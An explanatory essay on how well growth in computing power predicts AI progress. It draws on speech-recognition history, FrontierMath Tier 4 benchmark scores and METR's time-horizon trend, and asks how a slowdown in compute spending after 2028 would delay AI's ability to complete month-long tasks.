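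Moore's main conclusion was correct. He had said only that a steeper curve was needed, and neural networks provided one. Baidu trained its network on 12,000 hours of speech, about as much as a ten-year-old has heard. It beat human transcribers on most of the sets of read speech it was tested on. Levinson and Fortner also expected the existing methods to stall, but they thought machines would have to understand meaning.

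*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) predicted that by 2030 researchers would stop publishing papers whose main result was a lower word error rate on a standard test. With four years left, that has not happened, although some researchers now measure other things, such as whether a recogniser preserves email addresses. Hannun also expected voice assistants to improve only gradually, because computers would still struggle with long conversations and questions on many subjects. This second forecast already looks too pessimistic about language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a written test of difficult science questions, though this does not measure the performance of a voice assistant.

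Other predictions were that most speech recognition would run on people's own devices and that computers would do 99% of the work of transcription services. Error rates cannot settle these predictions, because the outcomes depend on what people buy and use.

### The case that returns are fading

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubted that such extrapolations could work at all. In an email quoted in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he wrote that physicists can extrapolate to distant galaxies because they understand quantities such as energy and gravity. He thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as that kind of quantity and expect more computation to produce more of it. His objection applies even if the loss curve is smooth, because loss may not measure what makes intelligence powerful.

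Sutskever has a different argument, which accepts that scaling worked. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest in a known recipe with little risk. But the supply of text for pre-training is finite, and he does not believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. He thinks the basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

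Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points to small models that beat much larger ones. One example, according to Dubach's summary, is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. As with the small speech recognisers that beat larger ones, this does not show that extra size is useless. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the larger models had longer time horizons.

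### The case that the trend continues

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

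| Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% (revised version) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% (revised version) |

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. But this access is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's score, because the model solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had withheld and only 25% of the others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also reached 87.8% on the revised version. These results are strong evidence against the expectation that progress would stall in 2025.

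It is less clear that computing power produced the rise in FrontierMath scores from 5% to 97.6% over these 14 months. At Epoch's rate of 3.6-fold a year, training compute would have grown about 4.5-fold in that time. Mertens and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, an easier test, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The FrontierMath rise is 6.7 in log-odds, which at that rate would take more than 100 million times the compute. FrontierMath scores may respond more strongly to compute, but a 4.5-fold increase in training compute is very unlikely to have produced most of the rise by itself.

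Companies may have increased other kinds of computing much faster. Sutskever said he had heard that they were spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on graded attempts at problems, than on pre-training. More computing per answer also helps. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% when Epoch counted problems solved in at least one of two runs. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* reports 48% for an agent system that coordinates work on a problem and 19% for the model Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

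Pre-training compute did not rise with every new model. The AI publication Transformer cites an estimate by Epoch that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, though Epoch's researchers expected the amount to rise again with GPT-6. OpenAI's announcement attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no compute figures that would let outsiders estimate how much each contributed.

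The size of the improvement also depends on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

A forecast based only on the first test would differ greatly from one based only on the last. FrontierMath Tier 4 is no longer much use for forecasting either, because scores on it have almost no room left to improve.

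### What a slowdown would do

METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Projections from this trend depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching tasks that take a person a month would require about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the past rate. That date would move back by about seven months if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if each doubling took twice as long.

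Whitfill and colleagues asked how a slowdown in computing power would change the doubling time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, and the methods improve through experiments, which also need compute. This leads to the following relationship:

growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

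A quantity's growth is the yearly change in its logarithm. The constant s measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and r how strongly methods respond to experiments. If training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast, and its doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

The researchers then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than under the simple trend, because more of the required progress falls in the slow period. The delays are longer if each increase in compute helps less than the last. In that case, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

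Rising cost is one reason to expect a slowdown. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems have been growing 3.55-fold a year, largely because companies spend more on each one. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If spending stopped rising, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year, the part that comes from cheaper computing. In Whitfill's model, the time horizon would then double only about every 26 months.

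Whether companies can spend $770 billion depends partly on how useful AI is by then. Revenue from useful systems can pay for more computing power, while disappointing systems could end the growth in computing power even if the scaling laws still held.

The model also leaves out research labour, human or AI. When the researchers added human labour, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, a small difference. But they assumed that AI systems would not take over the research and speed it up without more compute. METR's finding that AI assistance may already have accelerated Anthropic's progress casts doubt on this, unless extra computing for experiments caused most of the acceleration.

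### When a projection is reliable

A projection from computing power is most reliable when the method stays the same. Baidu's rule for how errors fall with more data worked well over one tenfold increase. Moore extended his lines almost four tenfold increases beyond his data, and by the time anyone had that much speech, the field had replaced the method. If Sutskever is right about a new age of research, forecasts based on current methods could go wrong for the same reason, predicting progress that is either too slow or too fast.

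The model also needs enough data to make use of the extra compute. The three Llama models that Whitfill and colleagues compared had 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters but were trained on the same text, and the gains in time horizon shrank for the largest. Some of the largest model's compute was used inefficiently because a model that size needed more text. After the researchers corrected for this, a single slope accounted for 95% of the variation within the model families, up from 91%.

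Finally, the measure has to track the ability in question. A curve could have perfectly predicted scores on the tests where recognisers first matched professional transcribers, and still given the wrong date for when a machine would recognise speech as well as a person in most settings.

A laboratory that plans to train the same model design with ten times the compute and enough text can predict the loss fairly well. It can predict a particular ability less well, and only if it has a test on which smaller versions have already improved steadily. Growth in computing power is not enough to predict when AI will reach human level, because that also requires guesses about future methods, future data and what to measure.
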